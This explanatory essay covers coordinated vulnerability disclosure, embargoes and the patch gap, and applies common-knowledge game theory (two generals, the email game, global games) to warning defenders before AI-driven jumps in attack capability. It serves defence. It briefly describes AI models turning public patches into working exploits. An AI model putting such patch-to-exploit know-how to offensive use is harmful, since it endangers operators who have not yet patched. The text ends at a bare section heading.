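# Warning Defenders Before a Predictable Jump in Attack Capability

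## Why defenders need to act together before a known threat arrives

People who defend computer systems sometimes know in advance that attacks are about to become easier. A researcher may have found a flaw in widely used software and promised to publish it on a certain day, or an AI company may have built a model that finds such flaws far faster than human experts and may expect its competitors to follow soon. The people who learn of the danger first can rarely make the repairs themselves, and they have no authority over the thousands of software makers, hospitals, town halls and volunteers who must.

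The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) for flaws, and publishes a running count. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. As far as it knew, they had fixed 629. Some of the reports were only days old, and 3,225 were sent without an outside firm checking them, so some may be mistaken. Still, Anthropic cannot release a new version of someone else's program or install it on someone else's computers.

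### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Suppose, for example, that a few volunteers maintain a small piece of code that unpacks compressed files, and that two companies have built it into their products, one into mail servers and the other into office printers. Each compressed file begins with a number that gives the length of its contents. The code sets aside that much memory and copies the contents in without checking that the number is correct. If an attacker puts a small number at the start of a long file, the code writes past the end of that space into neighbouring memory that controls what the computer does next. A careful attacker can choose what to write there.

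The missing check is the vulnerability, and the booby-trapped file is the exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding the vulnerability and used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two of code that compares the stated length with the real one. The vendor makes the software and writes the patch. The example has three vendors, because the volunteers' patch doesn't protect a printer until the printer company includes it in a new version of its software. The operator runs the system and must install the patch. If attackers use the vulnerability before a patch exists, it is a zero-day.

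Say a researcher finds the flaw and tells the volunteers on day 0. The volunteers release a patch on day 40, the mail-server company on day 45, and the printer company on day 70. A hospital that owns both products updates its mail server during monthly maintenance on day 60. Nobody there hears about the printer patch, so the printers stay open to attack for as long as they are in use.

Even the mail server may not be safe on day 60, because installing a patched package does not prove that the old program has stopped running. Someone has to restart the program. Syed and Khan (2026) make this point in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, about a flaw that the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed in October 2026.

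### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

A finder who publishes at once hands the flaw to attackers while operators have no remedy. A finder who keeps quiet leaves it for the next person to discover. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way between the two: the finder tells vendors privately and publishes after an agreed time or once a patch exists. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* records, has arranged such disclosures since 1988. The process runs roughly as follows:

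1. The finder writes a report that the vendor can reproduce, and sends it privately.
2. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against its other work.
3. If the vendor does not answer, or many vendors share the flaw, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which finds the right contacts and passes information between the parties.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch. The finder confirms that it works.
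5. The vendor, the finder and sometimes the coordinator publish advisories, which operators read.
6. Operators install the patch, or take some other protective step if they cannot.

According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, everyone involved in coordinated vulnerability disclosure keeps asking what to do with what they know, who else needs to know it, and when. The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

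Finders set a deadline because a vendor without one can put off the fix indefinitely. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the long-standing convention is to publish after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if the vendor produces one sooner. In the invented case, the researcher would publish the details on about day 85, which leaves printer owners 15 days to install their update. If the volunteers never wrote a patch, the researcher would publish on day 90.

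Two prominent finders changed these limits within days of each other in November 2026. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced its new policy in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Anthropic announced its changes in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Finder and period | Days from report to publication | Extra wait after a patch |
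|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 | none |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | none |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | none |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

Both teams blame AI. Anthropic said the 90-day window was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The company now sees flaws independently rediscovered more often. If someone else is likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months mostly helps the vendor keep to its schedule.

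Shortening deadlines quickly has practical drawbacks. Vendors told Silvanovich's team that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that vendors might rush to fix whatever had the shortest deadline ahead of worse flaws from other finders. Volunteer maintainers have less spare capacity than companies. By May 2026 they had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic reported an average patch time of two weeks, which would fit within a 30-day limit but presumably leaves out the slow cases. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days.

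### The embargo and the patch gap

Between the private report of a flaw and its publication, those who know of it agree to stay silent until a set date. This agreement, called an embargo, gives everyone who has to prepare a repair time to finish before attackers learn of the flaw. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) described an embargo that failed that November. His employer, a security company, had a day's notice of a serious flaw and was preparing protections for its customers when others published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

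In CERT/CC's experience, leaks become more likely as more parties join an embargo and as it lasts longer, so long embargoes among many vendors are hard to keep. Embargoes on the private mailing list for makers of Linux systems are short. Openwall, which hosts the list, counted 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026. The median embargo lasted 6.7 days and the longest lasted 57.7 days.

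Releasing a patch starts a second race, because attackers can study the patch to learn the flaw before users install it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the unpacking code will see a new check on the file's length, which shows where the flaw is. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take expertise and patience. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the task to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers are trying this too, and Google has found an AI framework designed to do it, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.

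The delay between a public fix and the first attempts to exploit the flaw can be very short. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes proposing a fix in public for a web library he helps maintain and, within minutes, seeing strangers probe his own server for that flaw. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, an assumption she calls reasonable but imperfect, so Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days of silence after a patch. Anthropic kept a shorter wait. The two disagree about how much withholding details after a patch still helps. It no longer stops an attacker with a good AI model and a little money, but it may hold back those who would only copy a published method.

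### When vendors share a flaw

When many products contain the same code, one vendor's patch exposes every other vendor's customers. Linux is the clearest case. One community of developers produces its core, the kernel, and organisations such as Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE package it into complete systems called distributions. Users rely on their own distribution as their vendor.

Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026), the security firm Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, a fix entered the public kernel code on 1 April, and the flaw was made public on 29 April. A working exploit soon became public. On 30 April, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), no distribution had yet shipped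 a repaired kernel. By then, anyone who understood the 1 April change had had four weeks to exploit the flaw.

The distributions had missed Copy Fail because nobody singled it out for them. Greg KH (2026), the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, held that once a fix reaches the main copy of the kernel, "our role is over", and pointed out that the kernel team had published a severity score for the flaw. Solar Designer (2026), writing from Openwall on a public security list, found that the team had scored 168 flaws that same day, from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, with Copy Fail at 7.8. He asked for direct notice about a week before publication, and never more than 14 days. Theori could have sent the notice itself, but the rules made that awkward, since a finder had to go to the kernel team first and wait for the fix before writing to the distributions. Another research firm, Qualys, had already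 decided to deal only with the kernel team because it found working with both groups so hard.

The embargo on a second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, failed a week later. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw privately on 30 April and planned to publish on 12 May. In the meantime, a maintainer put a fix into public code, and an outsider remarked publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. An exploit appeared on 7 May, and Kim released his own account the same day. James (2026), of the Gentoo distribution, quoted and endorsed a message from a researcher who had published an exploit. The researcher said he had built it from the public fix and had never been in touch with anyone under the embargo. By 8 May, AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*.

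### Capability shocks and where they come from

Monthly updates deal with most flaws. A capability shock is a jump in what attackers can do that is large enough to make existing defences and repair schedules inadequate. It is predictable if some defenders can see it coming, even if its date or size is uncertain. A shock from a zero-day that only attackers know about is unpredictable, so no defender can warn of it.

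Some shocks arrive on a date known in advance. Everyone could tell decades ahead when programs that stored years as two digits would misread the year 2000, and this error could cause harm without an attacker.

Others come from a flaw whose finder has set a publication date, so the date is certain and a few people already know the details. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw, while withholding the flaw itself (Willis, 2025). Attackers will learn of the flaw by the publication date and may learn of it sooner. In the PHP case, Amazon's cloud division saw attempts at exploitation before publication. Madhavapeddy found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw in his library from a rough idea of what it was about, so a warning has to leave out a great deal to avoid helping attackers.

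A leaked weapon is a finished exploit that someone has stolen, usually from a government that kept it for its own use. The owner knows which flaw it targets and can tell the vendor, but cannot know when the thieves will publish or use it.

The vaguest source is a general advance in attack tools. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, which it was then sharing only with selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Quantum computers able to break today's encryption are another example. Defenders can tell that attacks will become more capable but can only guess when, and they have no particular flaw to repair, so the warning is easy to put aside.

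### What a warning is for

A warning can serve three different tasks, and they depend to different degrees on what other organisations do.

The first is getting vendors to release together, and whether each vendor should wait depends almost entirely on what the others do. Suppose the mail-server company has its patch ready on day 45 and the printer company needs until day 70. Waiting exposes the mail-server company's customers for 25 more days to anyone who finds the flaw independently. Waiting makes sense only if the printer company will finish and nobody else will publish first. If the mail-server company expects someone to publish early, its customers are better off with the patch now. The printer company and the volunteers have to make the same guess about the mail-server company, so common knowledge matters (everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on). As rediscovery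 becomes more common, waiting becomes riskier and the arrangement more fragile.

Installing updates quickly is mostly a matter for each operator alone. A hospital's update protects its mail server whether or not the bank across the road installs one. There are exceptions, such as worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one unpatched machine to the next. But operators mainly need to know which of 168 flaws with alarming scores is worth a night's work, and they can learn that about as well from a private letter as from a public announcement.

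The remaining task is to get organisations to spend money or accept downtime before anyone can identify a specific flaw. Some preparations help an organisation whatever others do. Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logging. Other preparations work only if partners prepare too. A hospital can practise taking its records offline for an evening only if the laboratories it works with can manage without them, and being ready to install a patch within a day helps little if the printer company still needs 70 days to write it. A firm that pays for these preparations when its competitors do not is also at a cost disadvantage.

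Project Zero's staged deadlines are this last kind of warning, addressed to vendors. Some vendors had told Silvanovich's team that those who could not meet the limit might stop trying if it fell all at once. The team instead gave vendors nearly fourteen months' public notice of the 30-day limit, so each can see that the others face the same date.

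## The game theory of common knowledge, applied to patching

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, such as the mail-server company's decision whether to wait for the printer company before releasing its finished patch. It can show fairly exactly which kinds of warning let people act together, and one of its best-known results is that sending more messages can make things worse.

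### Mutual and common knowledge

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw writes separately to the two companies. Both know about the flaw, so it is mutual knowledge, but each may think it is the only one that was told. If the researcher instead tells them both on one conference call, each knows about the flaw, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. The flaw is then common knowledge, even if the call gave them no more technical detail than the letters would have.

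Let K(E) mean that everyone in the group knows E, which is called mutual knowledge of E. Then K(K(E)) means that everyone knows that everyone knows E. E is common knowledge if K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), and so on without end are all true. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the idea in *Convention* (1969), and the economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

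Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts. Lewis's answer to this problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains, was to look for a single event that generates the whole series. Everyone observes the event, can tell that the others have observed it too, and can infer E from it. The conference call is such an event. The people on it could work out any level of the series if asked, provided they trust each other to draw the same conclusions.

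### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Two generals camp on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messengers, who have to cross the valley and may not get through. The first general sends word to attack. He can't tell whether the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so the first confirms it, and the exchange has no natural end.

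Computer scientists knew this puzzle as the coordinated attack problem, and Halpern and Moses (1990) gave it its standard analysis in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They showed that generals who will not risk attacking alone need common knowledge of the attack, and that unreliable messages can never create it. If some exchange of messages did lead both generals to attack, there would be a shortest one that worked. The sender of its last message would not know whether it arrived, so he would attack either way. The other general must never leave him to attack alone, so he would have to attack even if the message were lost. The exchange would then work without its last message, so it could not be the shortest.

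Vendors who agree on a release date by email face the same problem as the generals, at least formally. They still coordinate routinely, partly because they do not insist on certainty. Putting numbers on the choice helps show how much certainty they need.

### Two defenders on one network

A hospital and a laboratory share a network. Each can harden its systems at a cost of 6. If a capability shock comes and both have hardened, each gains 10. Hardening is worth nothing if no shock comes, or if only one has hardened, because attackers get in through the other. An institution that waits gets 0. Before any warning, both put the chance of a shock at 20%. If the shock comes, the hospital's result is as follows, and the laboratory's is the mirror image.

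| | Laboratory hardens | Laboratory waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital hardens | 10 − 6 = 4 | −6 |
| Hospital waits | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the hospital's estimate of the chance that the shock comes and the laboratory hardens. Hardening is worth 10p − 6 on average, so the hospital should harden only if p is at least 60%. Without a warning, p is at most 20%, even if the laboratory is certain to harden. Hardening would therefore lose at least 4 on average, so both the hospital and the laboratory wait.

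Suppose a government agency broadcasts a warning whenever a shock is coming, and the hospital and the laboratory each have a 95% chance of hearing it. A hospital that hears the warning knows that the shock is real and that the laboratory has probably heard too. If the laboratory hardens whenever it hears the warning, hardening is worth 0.95 × 10 − 6 = 3.5 to the hospital. The same holds for the laboratory, so the two can settle on hardening whenever they hear the warning. This can work even if some warnings are false. If false warnings are as likely to be heard as true ones, the arrangement holds as long as at least 63% of warnings are true, since 0.63 × 0.95 × 10 is about 6.

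The two defenders lack common knowledge of the broadcast, because each has a 5% doubt about whether the other heard it. They do have common p-belief, a weaker condition introduced in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When both defenders have heard the broadcast, each is 95% sure that both have heard it, 95% sure that both are 95% sure, and so on at every level. Hardening requires only 60% confidence, so this is more than enough.

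Even after a public warning, the hospital and the laboratory may both wait. If the hospital expects the laboratory to ignore the broadcast, hardening costs it 6 and achieves nothing, so it waits. If the laboratory expects the same of the hospital, it waits too. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this pair of choices an equilibrium. The warning adds a second equilibrium, in which both harden, but doesn't remove the first.

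### How confirmations can ruin a warning

In a version with private email instead of a broadcast, the hospital learns for certain whether a shock is coming. If one is, its computer automatically sends a warning to the laboratory. The laboratory's computer automatically confirms receipt, the hospital's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. The process resembles the electronic mail game that Rubinstein (1989) devised to test whether a large but finite number of levels of knowledge is nearly as good as common knowledge.

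On average it is the hundredth message that goes missing, so each side typically ends up with about fifty messages from the other. Yet at a cost of 6, neither ever hardens. The proof starts from the defender who knows least:

1. Suppose the laboratory has received nothing. Either no shock is coming (80%), or one is coming and the warning went missing (20% × 1% = 0.2%). The chance of a shock is about 0.25%, and the laboratory waits.
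2. Suppose the hospital knows that the shock is coming but has received no confirmation. Either its warning went missing (1%), or the warning arrived and the confirmation went missing (99% × 1% = 0.99%). Its own warning is very slightly the likelier loss, at 50.25%. In that case the laboratory has received nothing and is waiting. So the chance that the laboratory hardens is at most 49.75%, which is less than 60%, and the hospital waits.
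3. Suppose the laboratory has received the warning and nothing since. With probability 50.25% its confirmation went missing, so that the hospital is in the position just described and is waiting. The laboratory waits as well.

The same step applies after any number of messages. Each side always ends by observing silence, which is slightly more likely than not to mean that the other side is one step behind.

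The remedy is to switch off the confirmations. The hospital sends one warning, which arrives 99% of the time, and the laboratory doesn't reply. If the laboratory hardens when it receives the warning, the hospital's expected gain from hardening is 0.99 × 10 − 6 = 3.9. A laboratory that receives the warning knows that the shock is real and that the hospital is hardening, so it gains 4 by hardening too. Hardening is an equilibrium again, although the laboratory knows that the hospital can't be sure the message arrived. Because the hospital doesn't expect a reply, not getting one doesn't lower its 99% confidence that the warning arrived.

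If hardening costs 4 instead of 6, each defender needs only 40% confidence that the other will harden. A hospital that has sent its warning and received no confirmation is still 49.75% sure that the laboratory received it. If the laboratory hardens whenever it receives the warning, the hospital's expected payoff from hardening is 4.975 − 4 = 0.975, so it can go ahead. The laboratory can then safely harden on receiving a single message. Hardening can therefore be an equilibrium even with an endless chain of confirmations, though both waiting is still an equilibrium.

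Once the first email arrives, the two have common 49% belief in the shock, but they never reach common 60% belief. Lederman's doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, points out that Rubinstein's result requires the loss from acting alone to exceed the gain from acting together. This condition holds at a cost of 6, where the possible loss is 6 and the possible gain is 4. It fails at a cost of 4, where the loss is 4 and the gain is 6.

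The thesis adds that the game's result depends on other conditions that seldom hold in ordinary life. People stop replying after a message or two, and a known limit on the number of messages is enough to make action possible again. Binmore and Samuelson (2001) found that action is also possible when sending messages is voluntary and paying attention to them takes effort. So there is no need to worry that a hospital's "thanks, received" will undo a warning. The practical danger is a procedure that teaches people to expect a reply at every stage and to hold off when one doesn't come.

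### When each defender judges the danger separately

In the email game, each defender is unsure only about what the other has received. In a global game, each defender makes their own slightly inaccurate estimate of the stakes. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) began this branch of the theory.

Suppose, in the example, that everyone knows the shock is coming but nobody knows exactly what hardening will cost. The hospital and the laboratory each estimate the cost, with a small error that the other can't see. Suppose each hardens if its estimate is below some cutoff. A hospital whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the laboratory's estimate is higher or lower. It therefore puts the chance that the laboratory hardens at about one half, so hardening is worth about 5 minus the cost. A defender at the cutoff must be indifferent between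 hardening and waiting, so the cutoff has to be 5.

The only equilibrium is for defenders to harden when the cost appears to be below 5 and wait when it appears to be above 5, however small the errors in their estimates. This holds provided that the cost could conceivably be low enough that a defender would harden, and high enough that a defender would wait, whatever anyone else did. At a cost of 6, both wait, even though each would gain 4 if they hardened together. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applies the same reasoning to speculators deciding whether to sell a currency. It concludes that tiny private uncertainties can settle an outcome that would otherwise depend on everyone's guesses about everyone else.

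This suggests two ways a warning could move defenders from waiting to hardening. One is to bring the cost of hardening down from 6 to below 5, perhaps by lending staff or by promising a hospital that nobody will penalise it for the downtime. The other is to make the warning public enough that each defender's confidence that the others will harden rises well above one half. Morris and Shin argued in later work that people give public news more weight than its accuracy deserves, because they also use it to predict what others will do. A mistaken public warning therefore does more damage than a mistaken private one.

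### What people do in the laboratory

Theory predicts that common knowledge should sharply affect whether people take a joint risk. The psychologists Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger profit, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together.

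Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a version with a butcher and a baker. The baker can make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher makes hot dogs only if their price is high enough that day. Some bakers heard the price from a messenger and had no reason to think the butcher knew it. Others also learned that the messenger had told the butcher, with one or two levels of "he knows that you know". A last group heard the price over a public loudspeaker.

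About 10% of the bakers with private knowledge took the risk, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge and about 90% of those who heard the loudspeaker. Thomas gave round figures of about 15%, 50% and 85%, according to a press report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2015). Generals who insisted on certainty would treat one or two levels of shared knowledge as no better than none, but almost half of the bakers with shared knowledge took the risk. They seem to have acted on a rough degree of confidence in the butcher, which is closer to common p-belief than to common knowledge.

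More recently, *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested what people infer from public events, using short stories in which, for example, two neighbours see a car crash. Participants rated their confidence that the characters knew about the crash at 87.7 out of 100, and their confidence in statements with six levels of "she believes that he believes" at 72.5. When beliefs were nested too deeply for anyone to follow, 63.3% of participants agreed with a commentator who thought the characters were entitled to them. However, 23.3% took the same view when one character had learned of the event only privately, without the other's knowledge. A hospital that receives a confidential warning may make this mistake and assume that the laboratory received one too.

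### Public rituals and private networks

The political scientist Michael Chwe made a broader argument about publicity in *Rational Ritual* (2001), which Pinker credits in Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025) with trying to bring these ideas to a wider public. Chwe proposed that public ceremonies are valuable partly because everyone present sees that everyone else is present. People at a coronation learn little that they didn't know, except that all the others have accepted the new king. Prominent advertising works similarly for products that are useful only if others buy them. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a new technology standard, where a buyer who sees the advertisement can assume that other buyers have seen it.

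Security has few ceremonies, but a press conference held by a named official on a date fixed in advance comes close. So does a meeting in one room, such as the meeting of bank chiefs in April 2026. A bulletin in a daily feed with forty others is legally as public as a press conference but far less public in practice, because no reader can assume that anyone else noticed it.

Chwe also modelled groups that have no public event and only talk among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the model as a revolt, but it translates easily to vendors. Say there are four vendors, each willing to hold back its patch if at least three of the four do so. Each knows how willing the vendors it talks to are, and which of them talk to each other. There are two ways to arrange four conversations:

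- In a square, vendor A talks to B and D, and C also talks to B and D. Vendor A knows that B and D are willing, so it knows that there are three willing vendors. But A knows nothing about C. If C were unwilling, B would see that and, knowing nothing about D, would not dare to hold back. So A can't count on B, and by the same reasoning nobody can count on anybody. All four release early.
- In a triangle with a tail, A, B and C all talk to each other and D talks only to C. The three in the triangle know that they are all willing and that all three know it. They hold back. D is left out and releases when it likes, which would break the embargo if the three had needed D.

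For the same number of conversations, whether vendors can coordinate a patch depends on whether enough of them to do the job are all in touch with one another. A group call puts them in touch without telling attackers anything. The vendors who released their DNS patches on the same day in 2008 had met in secret first.

### Whether common knowledge explains anything

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks common knowledge has very little to do with coordination. In his thesis, he imagines that the two generals have exchanged seventeen messages, each promising to attack. They would look ridiculous if they then stayed in camp and told their king that seventeen was not enough. He argues that each general needs only enough confidence that the other will attack. If an angel privately and truthfully told each of them that the other was going to attack, each should attack, even though neither would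 know what the other had been told.

Lederman's own explanation is that people predict each other's behaviour fairly automatically. Each general estimates how likely the other is to attack after a given number of messages, and for most people that estimate approaches certainty after four or five. A general attacks if the estimate is high enough for the stakes. Some people also consider what the other expects of them, but they seldom reason much further. He applies the same account to the electronic mail game, where people cooperate less often than after an open announcement, and attributes this to the strange set-up, which leads different players to compare it to different situations.

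Lederman's (2017) article *Uncommon Knowledge*, which has the same title as the thesis, goes further and argues that people don't have common knowledge even of things in plain view. Two perfect reasoners on a game show see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast. The hosts replace it with one whose mast is 300 cm. If both players press a button and the new mast is taller than the old, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone pays $100. Obviously both should press. But eyesight varies slightly, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to one player, for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After two hundred steps, they reach a mast no taller than the first one. So the players lack common knowledge that the new mast is taller, but they press the button anyway.

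Immerman (2021), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people often know the in-between cases can't arise. If both players know that the hosts own no mast between 100 cm and 300 cm, the argument can't proceed in small steps from one height to the other.

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) defends common knowledge in a different way. On the traditional definition, everyone has to acquire common knowledge at the same instant. Halpern and Moses found that if a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the recipient doesn't know when it was sent, its content never becomes common knowledge, however long the two parties wait. By the same standard, nothing anyone says in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because internet delay varies slightly. The 2024 paper drops the requirement of a shared instant and ties each person's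 knowledge to an event that person experiences, such as sending or receiving the message. When the sender sends the message, she knows that when the recipient receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on.

In one of their examples, a note sent by carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to arrive, but its content is still common knowledge under the new definition as long as the pigeon always arrives. In another, two generals each need an hour to prepare for an attack at sundown, and a messenger who leaves around noon takes one to two hours to travel between them. If they waited for traditional common knowledge, they would miss the battle. Under the new definition, one general can start preparing when he sends the messenger, and the other when the messenger arrives.

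The new definition depends on messages being guaranteed to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses say that it does not solve the electronic mail game, where messages can disappear. It doesn't solve Lederman's sailboat example either, because it coincides with the old definition when nobody learns anything over time, and the contestants' problem is what each can know of the other's mind.

Lederman seems to be right that defenders need confidence in what others will do, and that endless levels of knowledge matter only to the extent that they provide it. In the shared-network example, the hospital needs to be 60% sure that the laboratory will harden. A public warning may provide that confidence, but so could a contract, an audit, or the laboratory's record of acting on past warnings. Lederman's example of the generals also shows what a warning should contain. Even after an announcement that everyone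 has received the message, neither general would know whether the other will attack. Similarly, a list of the members who have promised to harden by Friday is a stronger message than "all members have been notified." The list would also make it less likely that everyone settles on waiting. Publicity still helps, since the experiments show a large gap between the effects of a loudspeaker and a private messenger, and Lederman's theory, like any other, has to explain that gap.

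### Is patching a coordination game?

The hospital and the laboratory face a coordination game because hardening benefits each of them only if both do it. Ordinary updates don't require this coordination. If a patch for the hospital's mail server takes staff time and downtime valued at 2 and removes a 50% chance of losing 10, it is worth 3 to the hospital whatever the laboratory does. If the hospital doesn't install the patch, the likely reason is that nobody read the notice, nobody was free to do the work, or someone feared the update would break the email, and common knowledge solves none of these problems.

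In some cases, knowing that others are patching makes a defender less likely to patch. If few organisations have patched against a worm, it may have a 50% chance of reaching a hospital. If nearly all of them have, the chance might drop to 5%. Suppose the hospital loses 10 if it is infected and 2 by patching. Patching then leaves it 3 better off on average when few others patch, but 1.5 worse off when nearly all do. The hospital does best when everyone else patches and it doesn't, so a public announcement that everyone is patching gives it a reason not to. Vaccination has the same problem. A warning that reports widespread action can therefore backfire with a worm, even though it helps in a coordination game.

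August and Tunca (2006) studied this kind of free-riding in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*. In their model, patching costs each user something, and each user who doesn't patch raises the risk for others who don't. They compared leaving users alone, making patching compulsory, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software, a rebate worked best when both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. When either was low, leaving users to decide worked best. For free software, a tax on use usually worked best, though it would be hard to collect from the users of a volunteer project. These policies change what patching is worth to the individual user, and none relies on users knowing what other users know.

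Security can also be a coordination game because one party's safety can depend on what others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airlines as an example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still carry a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The more careless the other airlines are, the less an airline gains from spending money on screening.

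In their model, an organisation that does not invest in security suffers a direct loss L with probability p, and with probability q it also causes that loss to its partner. Investing costs c and prevents the direct loss, but not a loss caused by the partner. Investing therefore saves pL if the partner also invests, but only p(1 − q)L if the partner does not, because the partner might have caused the loss anyway. Suppose L is 100 and p and q are both 20%. Investing is then worth 20 if the partner invests and 16 if it doesn't. If investing costs less than 16, both should invest whatever the other does, and if it costs more than 20, neither should. At a cost in between, such as 18, each should invest if and only if the other does. Each then pays 18 if both invest, and loses an average of 36 if neither does.

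Patching is a coordination game only in the middle range, which is where a warning gains from being public. Kunreuther and Heal also described tipping, in which getting a few of many organisations to invest can make it worthwhile for the others to follow. If a single supplier or large bank is connected to everyone, getting a private promise from that firm and announcing it to the rest may achieve more than a general alarm.

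### When to publish, if attackers are listening

A vendor under embargo has to decide when to release a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this decision alongside that of a public body, such as CERT/CC, which chooses when to publish the flaw. In the model, the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society.

For example, suppose each extra day without a patch costs customers 10 on average, and the vendor bears only 3 of this, through complaints and lost sales. Each additional day the vendor saves costs it more than the one before. The vendor will speed up until the last day it saves costs 3, but its customers as a group would want it to continue until the last day costs 10. The threat of publication narrows this gap by making delay more expensive for the vendor. Arora and his co-authors concluded that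 the public body should set a shorter period of secrecy to push the vendor, and that in some cases the patch and the publication should come on the same day. They also found that giving a vendor more time does not always lead to a better patch.

A deadline works this way only if the vendor believes it. Faster rediscovery of flaws by AI strengthens the model's case for a short deadline.

A public warning also reaches attackers, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose an unprotected operator has a 20% chance of being attacked without a warning, and a public warning raises this to 30% because some attackers learn from it. If nobody would have acted otherwise, the warning reduces the number of victims as long as more than a third of operators protect themselves. If the warning raises the risk to 60%, more than two thirds must do so. In general, the share that acts has to exceed one minus the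 ratio of the old risk to the new risk.

Two things therefore make a public warning safer. The first is that attackers learn little from it. If they are already using a flaw, as they were in the PHP case before its publication, a warning hardly raises the risk, and almost any response by defenders is a gain. Attackers also learn little from a warning that a more capable AI model is coming, since they can read the same announcements as everyone else. But they can learn a great deal from a warning about a particular library, as Madhavapeddy found.

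The second is that many operators can act immediately. A notice might reach the two-thirds mark if it comes with a tested patch or a setting that anyone can switch off. It won't if the flaw has no remedy, and would be better sent to vendors alone until they have one. Even a warning that passes the test can leave some people worse off. In the invented case, the hospital whose printers have no patch until day 70 gains nothing from a public notice on day 40, and the notice puts its printers in more danger.

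Whether a public warning is worth the extra danger depends on whether each defender's best choice depends on what the others do. If each operator benefits from patching whatever the others do, a private letter does as much good as a broadcast, so there is no reason to tell attackers more than the patch already reveals. If a few vendors must release together, they can coordinate on a private call. The case for warning everyone at once is strongest when the preparations depend on too many organisations to fit on one call and the warning names no particular flaw.

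## The year 2000 date problem: a fixed deadline and no attacker

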